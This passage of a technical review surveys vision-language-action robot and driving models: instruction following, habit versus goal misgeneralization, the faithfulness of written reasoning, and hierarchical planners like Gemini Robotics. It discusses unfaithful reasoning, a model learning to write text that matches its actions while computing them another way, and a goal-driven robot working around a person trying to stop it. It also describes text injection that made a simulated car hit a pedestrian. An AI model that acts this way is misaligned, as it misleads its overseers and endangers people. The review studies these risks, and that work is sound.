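Jiang and colleagues then estimated the share of the action module's attention input that comes directly from the words of the instruction. For $\pi_{0.5}$ the share was 26 to 28% on LIBERO, about 10% on the real robot and under 2% on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark with two-armed robots. They describe this contribution as weak. In one example, they changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the words naming the target stayed on the tomato sauce.

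The instruction can have a large influence even when its direct share is small, because the words can affect the image features first. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this by blocking attention between parts of $\pi_{0.5}$ and measuring its success rate.

| What they blocked | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Object |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0 | 99.5 |
| From the action module to the text | 96.5 | 98.0 |
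| Between text and images in the VLM | 11.5 | 71.5 |
| From the action module to the images | 4.0 | 0.0 |

In these two suites, the action module hardly needed direct access to the instruction, even though the instruction determines the task in LIBERO-Goal. But when the VLM could not combine text and images, success in LIBERO-Goal fell to about one in ten, as if the robot had received no instruction. For these short tasks, the image features already contain most of what the action module needs from the text by the time it runs. In the Long suite, however, where most tasks have two steps, blocking the action module's access to the text cut success from 93.5% to 39.0%. OpenVLA, by contrast, failed completely in every suite when its action tokens could not attend to the text.

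These results show which connections a model needs, but not what goes wrong when an unmodified model fetches the ketchup. Shi and colleagues caution against equating that failure with the failures caused by modifying a model.

#### Overwriting activations

Grant and colleagues recorded $\pi_{0.5}$'s activations during one task and wrote them into two layers of the action expert while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. In simulation, the robot followed the recorded task's path 99.6% of the time. On a real arm, the team moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 cm, and in all 50 trials the arm still went to the old spot and closed its gripper on empty air or on another block there. The team concludes that the policy relies on motor programs tied to fixed coordinates.

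The experiment supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. The expert has 18 layers, and the overwritten ones, numbered 16 and 17, are probably the last two, with little computation after them except the step that converts activations into movements. Replaying their recorded activations is therefore close to replaying the recorded movements, which would end at the recorded spot whatever the policy had learned. Without the injection, the arm went to the object's new position.

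Their changes to the VLM are more informative. With an empty instruction, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 6% of trials on LIBERO-Goal. Success rose to 80% when the team kept the instruction empty but inserted the VLM activations recorded under the correct one. Smaller edits at the instruction's token positions restored the choice of task in four of five models, while random edits and edits taken from the wrong task did not. So engineers can set the task in these models by editing activations inside the VLM. But the tests used an empty instruction, and it is less clear whether such an edit would still determine the task when the scene strongly suggests another one.

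### A habit, a goal or a gap in the data

A robot that takes the ketchup when asked for milk may be acting from habit, with the familiar scene triggering a practiced movement. Or it may have learned the goal of putting the ketchup in the basket, which would be a case of goal misgeneralization. The failure could also come from narrow datasets, which could produce either a habit or a misplaced goal.

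A robot acting from habit and one pursuing a goal behave differently when the scene changes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made several such changes in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they removed the salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up, the gripper still went to its usual place and closed on nothing. When they put alphabet soup there, the robot picked up the soup. When they moved the target, OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ coped with small shifts but failed completely beyond 0.2 units on the simulator's scale, and $\pi_{0.5}$ failed at about 0.4. The arm often moved toward the old location. These results look like habit, although the paper shows only one case each of the missing dressing and the soup, and reports no rate for either.

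Other results show that the habit is not simply a fixed path, and the object of the trained task seems to be a large part of the trigger. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, a policy followed the wrong object to its new position. Fang and colleagues removed the object of the trained task from some of their scenes and kept the new instructions. The average success rate of three models on the requested tasks rose from 20% to 40%. Removing one object should not have helped so much if the room alone had triggered the movement.

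One remedy, from *Correcting Where, Preserving How* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is a program that carries the gripper to the requested object and then returns control to the unchanged policy. The policy can often finish the job from there, whereas a robot pursuing the ketchup should have gone back for it. The result suggests habit more than goal pursuit, but the test is not clean, because the program also limits the policy's movements after the handover and can step in again.

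The most direct test would be to put a box between the gripper and the ketchup when the instruction asks for milk. A robot repeating a habit should push into the box or stall, while a robot pursuing the ketchup should find a way around it. The test needs a control in which the instruction asks for the ketchup, because a policy that has never seen a detour may fail for lack of skill. If the robot goes around the box under both instructions, it has a goal that the instruction did not give it. A similar test would start with the ketchup already in the basket and check whether the robot leaves it there. None of these studies ran either test.

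On the present evidence, these fine-tuned policies are best described as having a habit that the scene and the old object trigger together. A policy can learn by copying to follow an object that has moved a few centimeters, so this behavior does not show that the policy pursues an outcome. The habit probably comes from narrow data. $\pi_{0.5}$ uses its instructions in LIBERO-Goal, where the demonstrations require it, but mostly ignores them in LIBERO-Object, where they don't.

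The distinction between a habit and a misplaced goal matters for safety. A habit can do damage, but it is tied to familiar scenes and fails when something is in the way or an object is missing. A robot with a misplaced goal would work around obstacles, possibly including a person who tries to stop it.

### How far the remedies restore control

#### More varied demonstrations

If narrow data causes the problem, demonstrating several tasks in each scene should help. Hou and Zhao tried this with $\pi_{0.5}$. Training on one new task raised success on it from about 4% to 90%. When they trained on five new tasks and one original task, success on the new tasks reached only 28%, and it fell to 4% when they added the rest of the original tasks. They see this as a fundamental limitation of current VLA models, which seems premature because they used LoRA on a single consumer graphics card with small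 batches, and a larger training run might do much better.

Fang and colleagues had better results on a real robot. They gave $\pi_{0.5}$ 20 demonstrations of a main task in each scene and varied the number of demonstrations of the alternative tasks. Across four alternative tasks, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of those tasks, 8 of 40 with one demonstration of each, and 22 of 40 with two. A few demonstrations can evidently help a lot, at least in scenes with only three possible tasks.

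#### Amplifying the instruction

The same team also developed a method that works while the robot is running. It computes one movement with the instruction, $a_{\text{text}}$, and one without it, $a_{\text{none}}$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a=a_{\text{none}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{text}}-a_{\text{none}})$$

Suppose, using invented distances, that the ketchup is on the left and the milk is on the right. Without text, the policy would move the robot 10 cm left, and with a request for milk, it would move it 6 cm left. At $\omega=1.5$, the setting for $\pi_{0.5}$, the robot moves 4 cm left, still toward the ketchup. At $\omega=3$, the setting for OpenVLA-OFT, it moves 2 cm right, toward the milk. If the text does not change the movement, there is no difference to amplify, and if $\omega$ is too large, the robot becomes clumsy.

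The better version of the method trains a separate policy without language for $a_{\text{none}}$. It raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success on the requested tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut completions of the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. In many of the trials where the robot no longer did the old task, however, it didn't complete the requested one either. Combined with two extra demonstrations, the method raised the real robot's successes from 22 to 30 out of 40. It also increased the time needed to compute a group of movements from 80 to 133 milliseconds.

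#### Changing the training objective

Lian and colleagues change the loss instead, adding a term that rewards the network when its action features help it predict the instruction better than the scene alone does. This raised average success on four simulated tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%. Those tasks measure ordinary success under unfamiliar visual conditions, so they don't show whether a robot would switch to another object on request. The team's own inequality implies that a dataset with one task per scene cannot teach the robot what to do there under a different instruction. Any improvement in such scenes would have to come from other scenes or from the VLM's earlier training.

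#### Choosing the object outside the policy

Zhang and colleagues' program leaves the policy unchanged. A separate vision module locates the object named in the instruction, and the program checks whether the policy's predicted movements lead there. If not, it moves the gripper close to the object, to a position from which the demonstrations show the policy can continue. Without this help, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 39.0% of trials when the team changed one element of a trained task, and in 25.0% when that element was the object to pick up. Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75.0 on a real robot, with no loss on the original tasks.

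These are the largest gains among the remedies, but the policy itself follows instructions no better than before. A separate vision module now matches the instruction to an object, and the policy grasps it. This division of labor is close to SayCan's and brings back some of its benefits. An engineer can check which object the vision module has selected before the gripper reaches it, and can replace that module without retraining the policy.

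## Whether the network plans before it moves

A single network could offer the same kind of check as Zhang and colleagues' vision module if it wrote down its next step and then carried it out. One variant of RT-2 wrote a short plan before each action, but Brohan and colleagues did not test whether changing the plan changed the movement. Researchers have since built models that plan in words, rough movements or internal activations, and several groups have run that test on those that plan in words.

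### Straight from image to movement

OpenVLA generates no intermediate plan. It takes an image and an instruction and generates seven action tokens, and the instruction is the only text a person can read. The network may represent later steps in its activations, but its training doesn't require this, and engineers wouldn't know where to find them.

VLA models that don't write out a plan can still complete tasks with more than one step. *Coarse-to-Control* (2026) lists a success rate of 94.5% for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO's Long suite, compared with 95.0% for the paper's own planning model. So a robot doesn't need a written plan for such tasks, and people can't count on VLA models in general to have one. This evidence covers only short, practiced sequences, though.

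### A plan in words

Language models often do better on hard questions when they write out intermediate steps first, which researchers call chain of thought. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to robots in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (ECoT). They trained a model with OpenVLA's architecture to write the same types of statement in the same order before each action. The model restates the task, lists the steps, picks the current one, names a movement such as "move left", and then gives the pixel positions of the gripper and the objects in view. It generates the action tokens last, with this text, the image and the instruction all in its context.

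The same VLM, trained on the same robot data without the text, succeeded in 44% of trials from a familiar camera angle and 30% from an unfamiliar one. Trained with the text, it succeeded in 66% and 64%. Most of these tasks were short but involved unfamiliar objects, positions or wording, so the results show better generalization more than better performance on long tasks. A version that wrote only about subtasks succeeded in 48% of trials from both angles, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the statements tied to the scene.

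Zawalski and colleagues added this reasoning afterward to 2.5 million time steps recorded while operators steered the robot. A program turned the next few steps of recorded motion into a phrase, and Google's Gemini wrote a plan and a short justification to fit. The training text therefore explains movements that an operator had already made.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), by the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind, describes a VLA model that writes short passages of text between movements. Each passage names the next step, such as picking up a tennis ball with the left hand, and describes how the arms, hands and head should move. The model adds the passage to its context and then generates the actions. In one recording, a humanoid robot was packing a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. In the next passage, the model wrote that the robot should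 pick up the bottle with its left hand. This looks like goal pursuit, because the robot adapted its method when conditions changed.

The team reports a "sizable improvement" in progress on multi-step tasks, such as sorting clothes by color, when this thinking was turned on rather than off. On eight longer tasks, some of which required a web search or remembering an earlier scene, the thinking model made at most 44% progress alone but often came close to 80% when a separate planner gave it instructions.

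### A plan in rough movements

"Place the carrot on the plate" contains no information about the angle of the wrist or the path of the arm. The *Coarse-to-Control* model therefore plans in movements. In training, it takes up to 160 future time steps of a demonstration, divides them into chunks of $c$ steps and adds up the small movements $a$ within each chunk:

$$\bar a_i=\sum_{j=0}^{c-1} a_{t+ic+j}$$

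For the gripper, it keeps only the final state of each chunk. If four steps move the gripper 1, 2, 2 and 1 cm to the right and the last one also closes it, the coarse step is a 6 cm move to the right with the gripper closed. A tokenizer turns both the coarse steps and the precise actions into tokens from one vocabulary. The policy generates the coarse tokens first, then the precise ones with the coarse tokens in its context. The robot executes only the precise actions.

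Nobody can read these tokens directly, but developers can decode them into a path. In the paper's example, the path points toward the target before the model generates any precise action. An onlooker could see from the path where the gripper is going, but not which instruction or goal the movement serves.

With the coarse plan, average success on LIBERO rose from 96.45% to 97.90%. Success rose from 95.0% to 97.8% in the Goal suite, but only from 94.2% to 95.0% in the Long suite, which is four more successes in 500 trials. This comparison therefore does not support the paper's claim that the gains are largest on long tasks. The results on a real robot fit the claim better. The model averaged 62.5% over four tasks, the best of the methods compared, and scored below $\pi_0$ only on the shortest task.

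### A plan in activations

*Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man et al., 2026) compresses written reasoning into a few vectors. A teacher model, trained with reinforcement learning, writes about 250 tokens of reasoning. A student model learns to produce around six vectors instead, followed by points that trace a path across the image. A third model, the verbalizer, learns to turn the vectors back into text, and training favors vectors that decode into the teacher's better reasoning over those that decode into its worse reasoning. The action module receives the student's internal features for the path points, and the robot can run without the verbalizer.

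A person can switch on the verbalizer to read the plan, but its training rewarded text that resembles good reasoning, not predicting what the arm would do. The path points are probably a better guide, since the action module uses their features. Huang and colleagues report higher success rates and up to 89.3% less delay than earlier reasoning models. Those models write their reasoning out, so the comparisons do not measure what the vectors add over having no plan.

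The *World-Value-Action Model* of Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plans by comparing possible futures. One module predicts how the camera images will change, another estimates how much reward that future would bring, and an action module uses features from both. Before acting, the model repeatedly samples several futures and shifts its sampling toward those with high estimated rewards. The model produces no text. A person could perhaps watch the predicted video and read the reward estimate, but the estimate would not show why one future was better than another.

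Li and colleagues prove that the share of feasible movement sequences shrinks exponentially as the planning horizon grows, and argue that searching among learned futures avoids this problem. Their proof compares this search with choosing movements uniformly at random, which no trained policy does, so it doesn't show that the search outperforms an ordinary VLA model. They also report higher success rates than earlier methods, particularly on long tasks.

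This model fits the definition of goal pursuit better than ECoT does, because it selects actions for their predicted outcomes. That makes the hidden plan more worrying for oversight. The instruction influences which futures the model predicts, but a value network trained on a reward rule that engineers wrote determines which count as good.

### Changing the words and watching the robot

A model with a written plan first generates a text $z$ from the observation $o$ and the instruction $\ell$, and then an action $a$:

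$$\pi(a,z\mid o,\ell)=\pi(z\mid o,\ell)\;\pi(a\mid z,o,\ell)$$

The action may depend on the text, but the image and the instruction are available too, so the network can learn to ignore the text and still reproduce the demonstrations.

A higher success rate does not necessarily mean that the network planned before it moved. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) left the reasoning out of some training examples so that the policy could later run without writing any. On a set of 90 simulated tasks, this policy succeeded about 90% of the time without writing its reasoning, as did one that wrote its reasoning out, and both beat the same model trained without reasoning. So part of the benefit comes from learning to write reasoning during training. On a real robot, though, the policy that wrote its reasoning out performed best.

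Editing the text while the scene stays the same is a more direct test. Zawalski and colleagues tried this on three hard tasks where ECoT had succeeded only 32% of the time. A person could interrupt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT then rewrote the robot's reasoning to match, and the robot used the new text for five steps. Success rose to 80%. OpenVLA and RT-2-X benefited less from the same kind of help, which they received through their instructions. This is good evidence that ECoT's text affects its movements, although Zawalski and colleagues concede that the model could write one plan and follow another.

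#### Two tests of the same robot policy

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes new reasoning before every ten movements. They used LIBERO-Goal, where the model cannot infer the task from the scene alone. They replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". The table shows how often the robot completed the original task.

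| Instruction | Reasoning before the action | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Object names replaced | The model's own, from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names replaced | Reasoning for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, the correct reasoning raised success on all ten tasks, so the text clearly influenced the movement. But the effect was smaller than the team expected. They had predicted that the last figure would be 5 to 15 points below the first, and it was 38 points below.

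In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with the same model. They kept the instruction correct and ran the same 100 simulated episodes with different reasoning text. The robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with corrected reasoning, 90% with gibberish, 91% with none, and 91% with the stated actions inverted, for instance from "grasp" to "release". None of these differences was statistically significant.

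They also compared stated intentions to grasp or release with what the fingers did next. The fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, the opposite way in 14.9%, and hardly at all in the rest. The cases without movement are weak evidence of a mismatch, since a robot may plan a grasp while its arm is still moving toward the object. The opposite movements are harder to explain, especially since the fingers closed nearly three times as often as they opened when the stated intention was to release.

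The two studies are mostly compatible if DeepThinkVLA uses its reasoning as a second copy of the instruction. When the instruction is correct, the copy is redundant, so replacing it with gibberish does no harm. When the instruction is wrong, only the reasoning names the right object. The parts of the reasoning that would make it a plan, such as the state of the gripper or the next action, have little consistent effect.

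Karnik and colleagues also replaced object names under a correct instruction, and success did not fall, which fits less well with the other findings. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference from Trinh and colleagues' result. Their drop of about 20 points came from LIBERO-Goal, and they measured drops of only 3 to 6 points in the other suites.

Other models rely more on their written reasoning. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of GraspVLA in which the reasoning described a different task from the instruction. The robot completed the task described in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the instructed one.

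#### Driving models

Driving models are also VLA models, and their action is a planned path for the car. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning text of two of these models, ORION and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, in a driving simulator. As a control, they first reinserted each model's own text, which changed nothing.

ORION's text matched its driving in 74 to 100% of cases, depending on the situation, but the meaning of the text had little to do with the match. Nguyen and colleagues took a passage that had accompanied braking and inserted it at every step of another drive, which shortened the planned three-second path by an average of 0.44 meters. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 meters, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.85 meters. The text and driving apparently match because both depend on the same images.

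Alpamayo 1.5's driving matched its reasoning text less often, but the text influenced the driving much more. On an empty road, reasoning about a stopped car made the vehicle brake, and after 5.9 seconds it was 20 meters behind where it would otherwise have been. Someone who checked only whether the text matched the driving would therefore have trusted the wrong model.

This influence can also be dangerous. When Nguyen and colleagues placed a simulated pedestrian near the curb and inserted text saying that the road was clear, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. It hit the pedestrian in three of four trials when they stood in the middle of the lane. It always stopped for a car blocking the lane, whatever the text said. Alpamayo learned from real roads, and Nguyen and colleagues think the simulator's unfamiliar images made it rely on the text more than usual.

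Correct text can help for the same reason. Karnik and colleagues trained a separate model to detect when Alpamayo's reasoning was going wrong and to steer the next words. This raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%. On the 300 scenes where the car had originally strayed furthest from the recorded route, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. DeepThinkVLA's statements also became much more accurate with this method, but its success rate stayed at about 78%.

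### The time it takes to write

ECoT generates about 350 tokens per step, compared with OpenVLA's seven. Chen and colleagues measured 1 to 1.2 steps per second with full reasoning and at least 3.5 without it. Huang and colleagues say robotics and driving require 1 to 15 decisions per second, and note that models with long reasoning can take several seconds per decision, while objects around them keep moving. Monitoring adds to the delay. Karnik and colleagues' steering increased Alpamayo's computing time by 81%.

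Zawalski and colleagues reduced the delay by keeping the higher-level text fixed for five steps, which made the policy 24% faster without lowering its success rate. The plan remains readable but may be a few steps out of date. Chen and colleagues' policy writes no text when it runs and is about three times as fast as full reasoning. Fast-ThinkAct replaces the text with vectors. Both save more time but leave no text for an operator to read or correct.

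Developers who look only at success and speed have little reason to keep reasoning like DeepThinkVLA's, since the robot did no worse without it. Reasoning that does guide the robot is harder to remove, but generating it slows every decision. Developers will probably compromise on a short plan that the model updates less often than its movements, as $\pi_{0.5}$ does with its subtasks.

### Training the plan to matter

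*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrives at its action. The paper compares Alpamayo models on 200 driving scenes before and after RL. The planned path often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Under the paper's strictest definition of faithfulness, the action depends only on the last statement in the reasoning text. That is too strict for a robot arm, because a statement like "pick up the bowl" doesn't include the coordinates the arm needs. It is more reasonable to require that the text determine which object the robot goes for and what it does with it, and to let the images determine how it moves.

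Rewarding only good driving therefore doesn't ensure that the text matches the driving. Foutter and colleagues added a reward from a critic, a model trained to spot contradictions between the scene, the reasoning and the planned path. Compared with training on path accuracy alone, this raised the share of fully consistent outputs from 43.4% to 61.4% and the path error by about 4%. They also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model's reasoning and path both responded properly in 7.6% of these scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is roughly five scenes compared with three, though they describe it as a 1.6-fold improvement.

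Other developers train for the same property. *Mind to Hand* (2025), from the robot company Astribot, describes Lumo-1, a model trained with RL to make its reasoning and actions more consistent. Alpamayo 1.5 also had RL for this purpose, and inserted text affected it three to five times as much as it affected its predecessor, Alpamayo R1. Nguyen and colleagues credit the RL, but the newer model also had a stronger VLM and more training data, so the cause is uncertain. Such training can fall short, as it did for DeepThinkVLA. According to Karnik and colleagues, that model's RL was also meant to make its actions depend on its reasoning.

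Foutter and colleagues also acknowledge that a model rewarded for consistency can learn to write text that matches its actions while computing those actions some other way. ORION's close agreement between words and driving seems to be a case of this. The second reassurance, a plan that people can read, is therefore available only where developers train a model to write one and accept the delay. Even then, the plan is evidence about the next movement only if the movement depends on it. Developers have to check this for each model by changing the text and watching what the robot does.

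## Why a separate planner came back: Gemini Robotics

A network that writes a plan can still produce robot movements that don't follow it. Google DeepMind's recent systems avoid part of this problem by again dividing the work between two models. An embodied reasoning (ER) model, a VLM trained to answer questions about the physical world, plans the task and writes one command at a time. A VLA model turns each command and the robot's observations into movements. The VLA model receives the user's request only through these commands.

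This resembles SayCan, but the controller is now a general model that accepts commands in ordinary language, so the planner doesn't have to choose from a list of skills.

### From two models to one system

DeepMind introduced a VLA model and a separate VLM, Gemini Robotics-ER, in March 2025. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes using the VLM for tasks such as locating objects, choosing where to grasp them and finding the same point in pictures from two cameras. According to thevergetoday's *Google deepmind gemini robotics ai models*, early testers of the ER model included Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics. Robot makers could connect the ER model to their existing controllers.

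In September 2025, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* combined the two models into one system. The ER model became the "orchestrator", which talks with the user, plans, and decides when a step is finished. It calls the VLA model as a tool, just as it calls web search.

| Release | Planner | Controller | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini Robotics-ER | Gemini Robotics, or a robot maker's own controller | both kinds of model |
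| September 2025 | ER 1.5 | Gemini Robotics 1.5 | the planner calls the VLA model as a tool |
| July 2026 | ER 2 | Gemini Robotics 2, or the smaller On-Device 2 | control of a humanoid's legs as well as its arms; teams of robots |
| November 2026 | an ER model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | higher success rates and speed |

In the team's example, a user says "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London". With the user's permission, the ER model looks up the travel itinerary and a weather forecast and decides which clothes to pack. It then sends the VLA model a command for each item. The VLA model can divide each command into shorter pieces, and those into simple motions, before it outputs any numbers.

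| Level | Who produces it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | user | "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London" |
| Command | ER model | "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" |
| A few seconds of movement | VLA model | "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe" |
| Simple motion (optional) | VLA model | "move the gripper to the left" |
| Action | VLA model | numbers for the joints and hands |

After each command, the ER model uses the camera images to check whether the step succeeded. If the jacket has slipped to the floor, the model can order another attempt or change the plan. SayCan's stopping rule did not depend on what the cameras showed, so Gemini Robotics as a whole meets the definition of goal pursuit better than SayCan did. The user still supplies the goal as a typed sentence.

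Adding the ER model greatly increased the thinking VLA model's progress on the team's longer tasks. But some of these tasks required a web search, which the ER model handles, so the comparison measures access to tools as well as better planning.

### What the newer versions can do

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a test with Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik. A user asks it to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, walks to the shelves and puts it in the bin. Earlier Gemini Robotics models controlled only a humanoid's upper body. With ER 2 as planner, the system can work for several minutes and make hundreds of decisions.

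DeepMind also published charts of success rates for single tasks, and Utomo (2026) collected the figures in *Gemini Robotics 2*. The same trained VLA model controlled all of these robots.

| Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 with Inspire hands | pick up an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | from a table | 68.4% |
| | from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 with five-fingered SharpaWave hands | unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
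| | tie a trash bag | 44% |
| | close a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | use a dustpan | 32% |
| Two Franka arms with grippers | precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | sort different tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | general pick and place | 74.2% |

Rates like these explain much of a planner's value. Suppose a task requires picking up two objects from a table, and each attempt succeeds 68.4% of the time. A robot that tries each object once will get both 47% of the time. If a planner detects an empty hand after every failure and orders one more attempt, the chance of getting each object rises to 90%, and the chance of getting both to 81%, without any improvement in the robot's grip. This assumes that failures are independent and that a failed attempt leaves the object within reach.

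Recognizing success is still hard for the planner. In DeepMind's tests, ER 2 was 82.4% accurate at judging from video whether a task had succeeded. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model was right 57.4% of the time when it had to place a video frame in one of five stages of a task, from just begun to nearly finished. It did better (91.3%) at finding the frame in which something important happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee.

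DeepMind also had ER 2 and its predecessor, ER 1.6, direct different controllers. Utomo lists the results.

| Controller | Directed by ER 1.6 | Directed by ER 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person steering the robot remotely | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| VLA model on a real robot | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| VLA model in simulation | 37.4% | 42.9% |

A person can presumably carry out most of the physical steps, so many of the failures with a human operator probably came from the planner giving wrong instructions or misjudging when a step was finished. Performance drops another 14 points when a VLA model replaces the person. Utomo attributes this drop to the operator's ability to fill in what an instruction leaves out and recover from a bad grasp, which seems plausible. Better planners would therefore help a lot, even with the same controllers.

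#### The trial at Mercedes-Benz

DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10, 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable VLA model. The evaluation covered more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box, serving food with tongs and transferring liquids with a pipette. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that success rates rose by 30 to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and that the robots worked 20 to 30% faster. These are presumably relative increases, so a 100% rise could mean going from 40% to 80% or from 5% to 10%.

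The most practical result came from active car production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. An Apollo 2 robot picked metal brackets from bins of loose parts in the order the line needed them and put each in the right container. An ER model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Together they succeeded 96% of the time.

DeepMind has not disclosed how many trials this involved, how long they took or how fast the robot had to work. It is also unclear whether the 96% success rate is for single brackets or whole kits. If it is for single brackets, the robot would fill a kit of ten without a mistake only about two thirds of the time, rather than 96% of the time. Either way, 96% on a working production line is far better than the 78.9% that version 2 achieved at sorting tools into kits, though the tasks and robots differ.

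The factory result also depended on extra training. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that a few weeks of post-training had improved the model considerably and that performance fell only slightly on the real line. According to the most detailed study of these systems so far, such training can make a VLA model worse at following a planner's commands.

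### How a two-level policy works

Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, studied what they call hierarchical VLA systems. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, describe every such system with the same formula. At time $t$, the planner has the user's instruction $I$ and a memory $m_t$ of processed observations, and it chooses a command $\ell$. The controller has the current observation $o_t$ and the command, and it chooses an action $a_t$. Adding up over all possible commands gives the policy of the whole system:

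$$\pi(a_t\mid o_{\le t},I)=\sum_{\ell}\pi_{\text{VLA}}(a_t\mid o_t,\ell)\;\pi_{\text{VLM}}(\ell\mid m_t,I)$$

(Hu and colleagues write the sum as an integral.) Here $I$ does not appear in the controller's term, so the controller cannot skip the command and work from the original request, as a single network that writes out its reasoning can. But it still receives the camera images, which can lead it to do a familiar task instead of the one in the command.

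For example, suppose a user wants milk, and the planner outputs "pick up the milk" with probability 0.9 and "pick up the ketchup" with probability 0.1. If the controller goes for the milk 90% of the time when given the first command and never when given the second, the robot goes for the milk with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A perfect planner would raise this to 0.90. If the controller instead tends to fetch ketchup and goes for the milk on command only 13% of the time, as the fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ did in the grocery scenes of Jiang and colleagues, the probability is 0.9 × 0.13 = 0.12, and a perfect planner would raise it only to 0.13.

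#### The loop and its stopping condition

The planner is too slow to choose a new command for every movement, so the system runs an outer loop and an inner loop. In the outer loop, it adds new camera images, or a text description of them, to the memory and queries the planner for a command. In the inner loop, the controller chooses actions for that command until a stopping condition $\beta(o_t,t)$ is met, and control then returns to the planner. The idea comes from the options framework, a 1999 proposal in RL research for choosing among behaviors that each last for many steps.

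Hu and colleagues compared three stopping conditions on simulated tasks with a two-armed robot. The simplest was a timer that returned control to the planner every eight seconds. In the second, the planner estimated how long each command would take. The third used a success detector, a VLM that checked whether the robot had completed the command.

| Stopping condition | Long tasks | Tasks that require reasoning |
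|---|---|---|
| Eight-second timer | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Planner's estimate of the time needed | 43.5% | 72.3% |
| Success detector | 57.4% | 80.9% |

The estimates probably did badly because the planner couldn't predict how many attempts the controller would need. The success detector worked best, but it used simulator data on which objects were touching, which a real robot would not normally have. To find out how much accuracy matters, the team added random errors to the detector's answers. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false reports of success did much more damage than false reports of failure, because they made the planner move on while the cup was still on the table. ER 2's error rate of about 18% on video falls between the 10% and 30% the team tested, although benchmark errors need not resemble errors during a task.

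Hu and colleagues recommend a timer of four to eight seconds for systems without a good detector. With longer intervals, the robot often ran out of time on tasks with several steps.

### What a good planner adds

The main comparison tested the same VLA model in three setups. The flat version received the user's instruction directly. The naive hierarchy added a planner that worked from raw images, did not reason before answering, had no memory and used a timer. The best hierarchy combined a reasoning planner with the success detector, a text description of which objects were touching, and a summary of what the controller had achieved in earlier attempts.

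Short tasks were instructions like "Put the banana in the bowl". Long tasks required several such steps, and reasoning tasks described an object indirectly, as in "Put the sourest fruit in the bowl". Each simulation result in the table is an average over five tasks, with 200 trials per task.

| System | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks | Real robot, fruits placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
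| VLA model alone | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |
| Naive hierarchy | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| Best hierarchy | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

A simple planner made no difference on short tasks, as one would expect, since the user's instruction was already a suitable command. On long tasks, the best system succeeded more than two and a half times as often as the VLA model alone. Some of that advantage depends on the simulator's contact data. In a separate test on long tasks, contact data raised success from 38.8% to 52.4%, while boxes that a VLM drew around objects raised it to 47.9%. The boxes did not help on reasoning tasks.

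The real robot had no such data, so the team used the boxes and an image-based detector. The robot had to put fruits on plates of the same color. Correct placements rose from 3 to 12, which is a large improvement, but the result comes from five trials of one task. In one trial the robot misplaced a fruit and later corrected the mistake.

Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with different models, using Alibaba's Qwen3-VL as the planner and VLA models from the $\pi$ family as the controller. The tasks took place in grocery scenes adapted from LIBERO-Object. In one, the robot had to put "the condiment you would put on a hot dog" in the basket, and then the drink one would pour over cereal. The VLA model alone succeeded in 43.3% of trials, the naive hierarchy in 70.0% and the best hierarchy in 83.8%.

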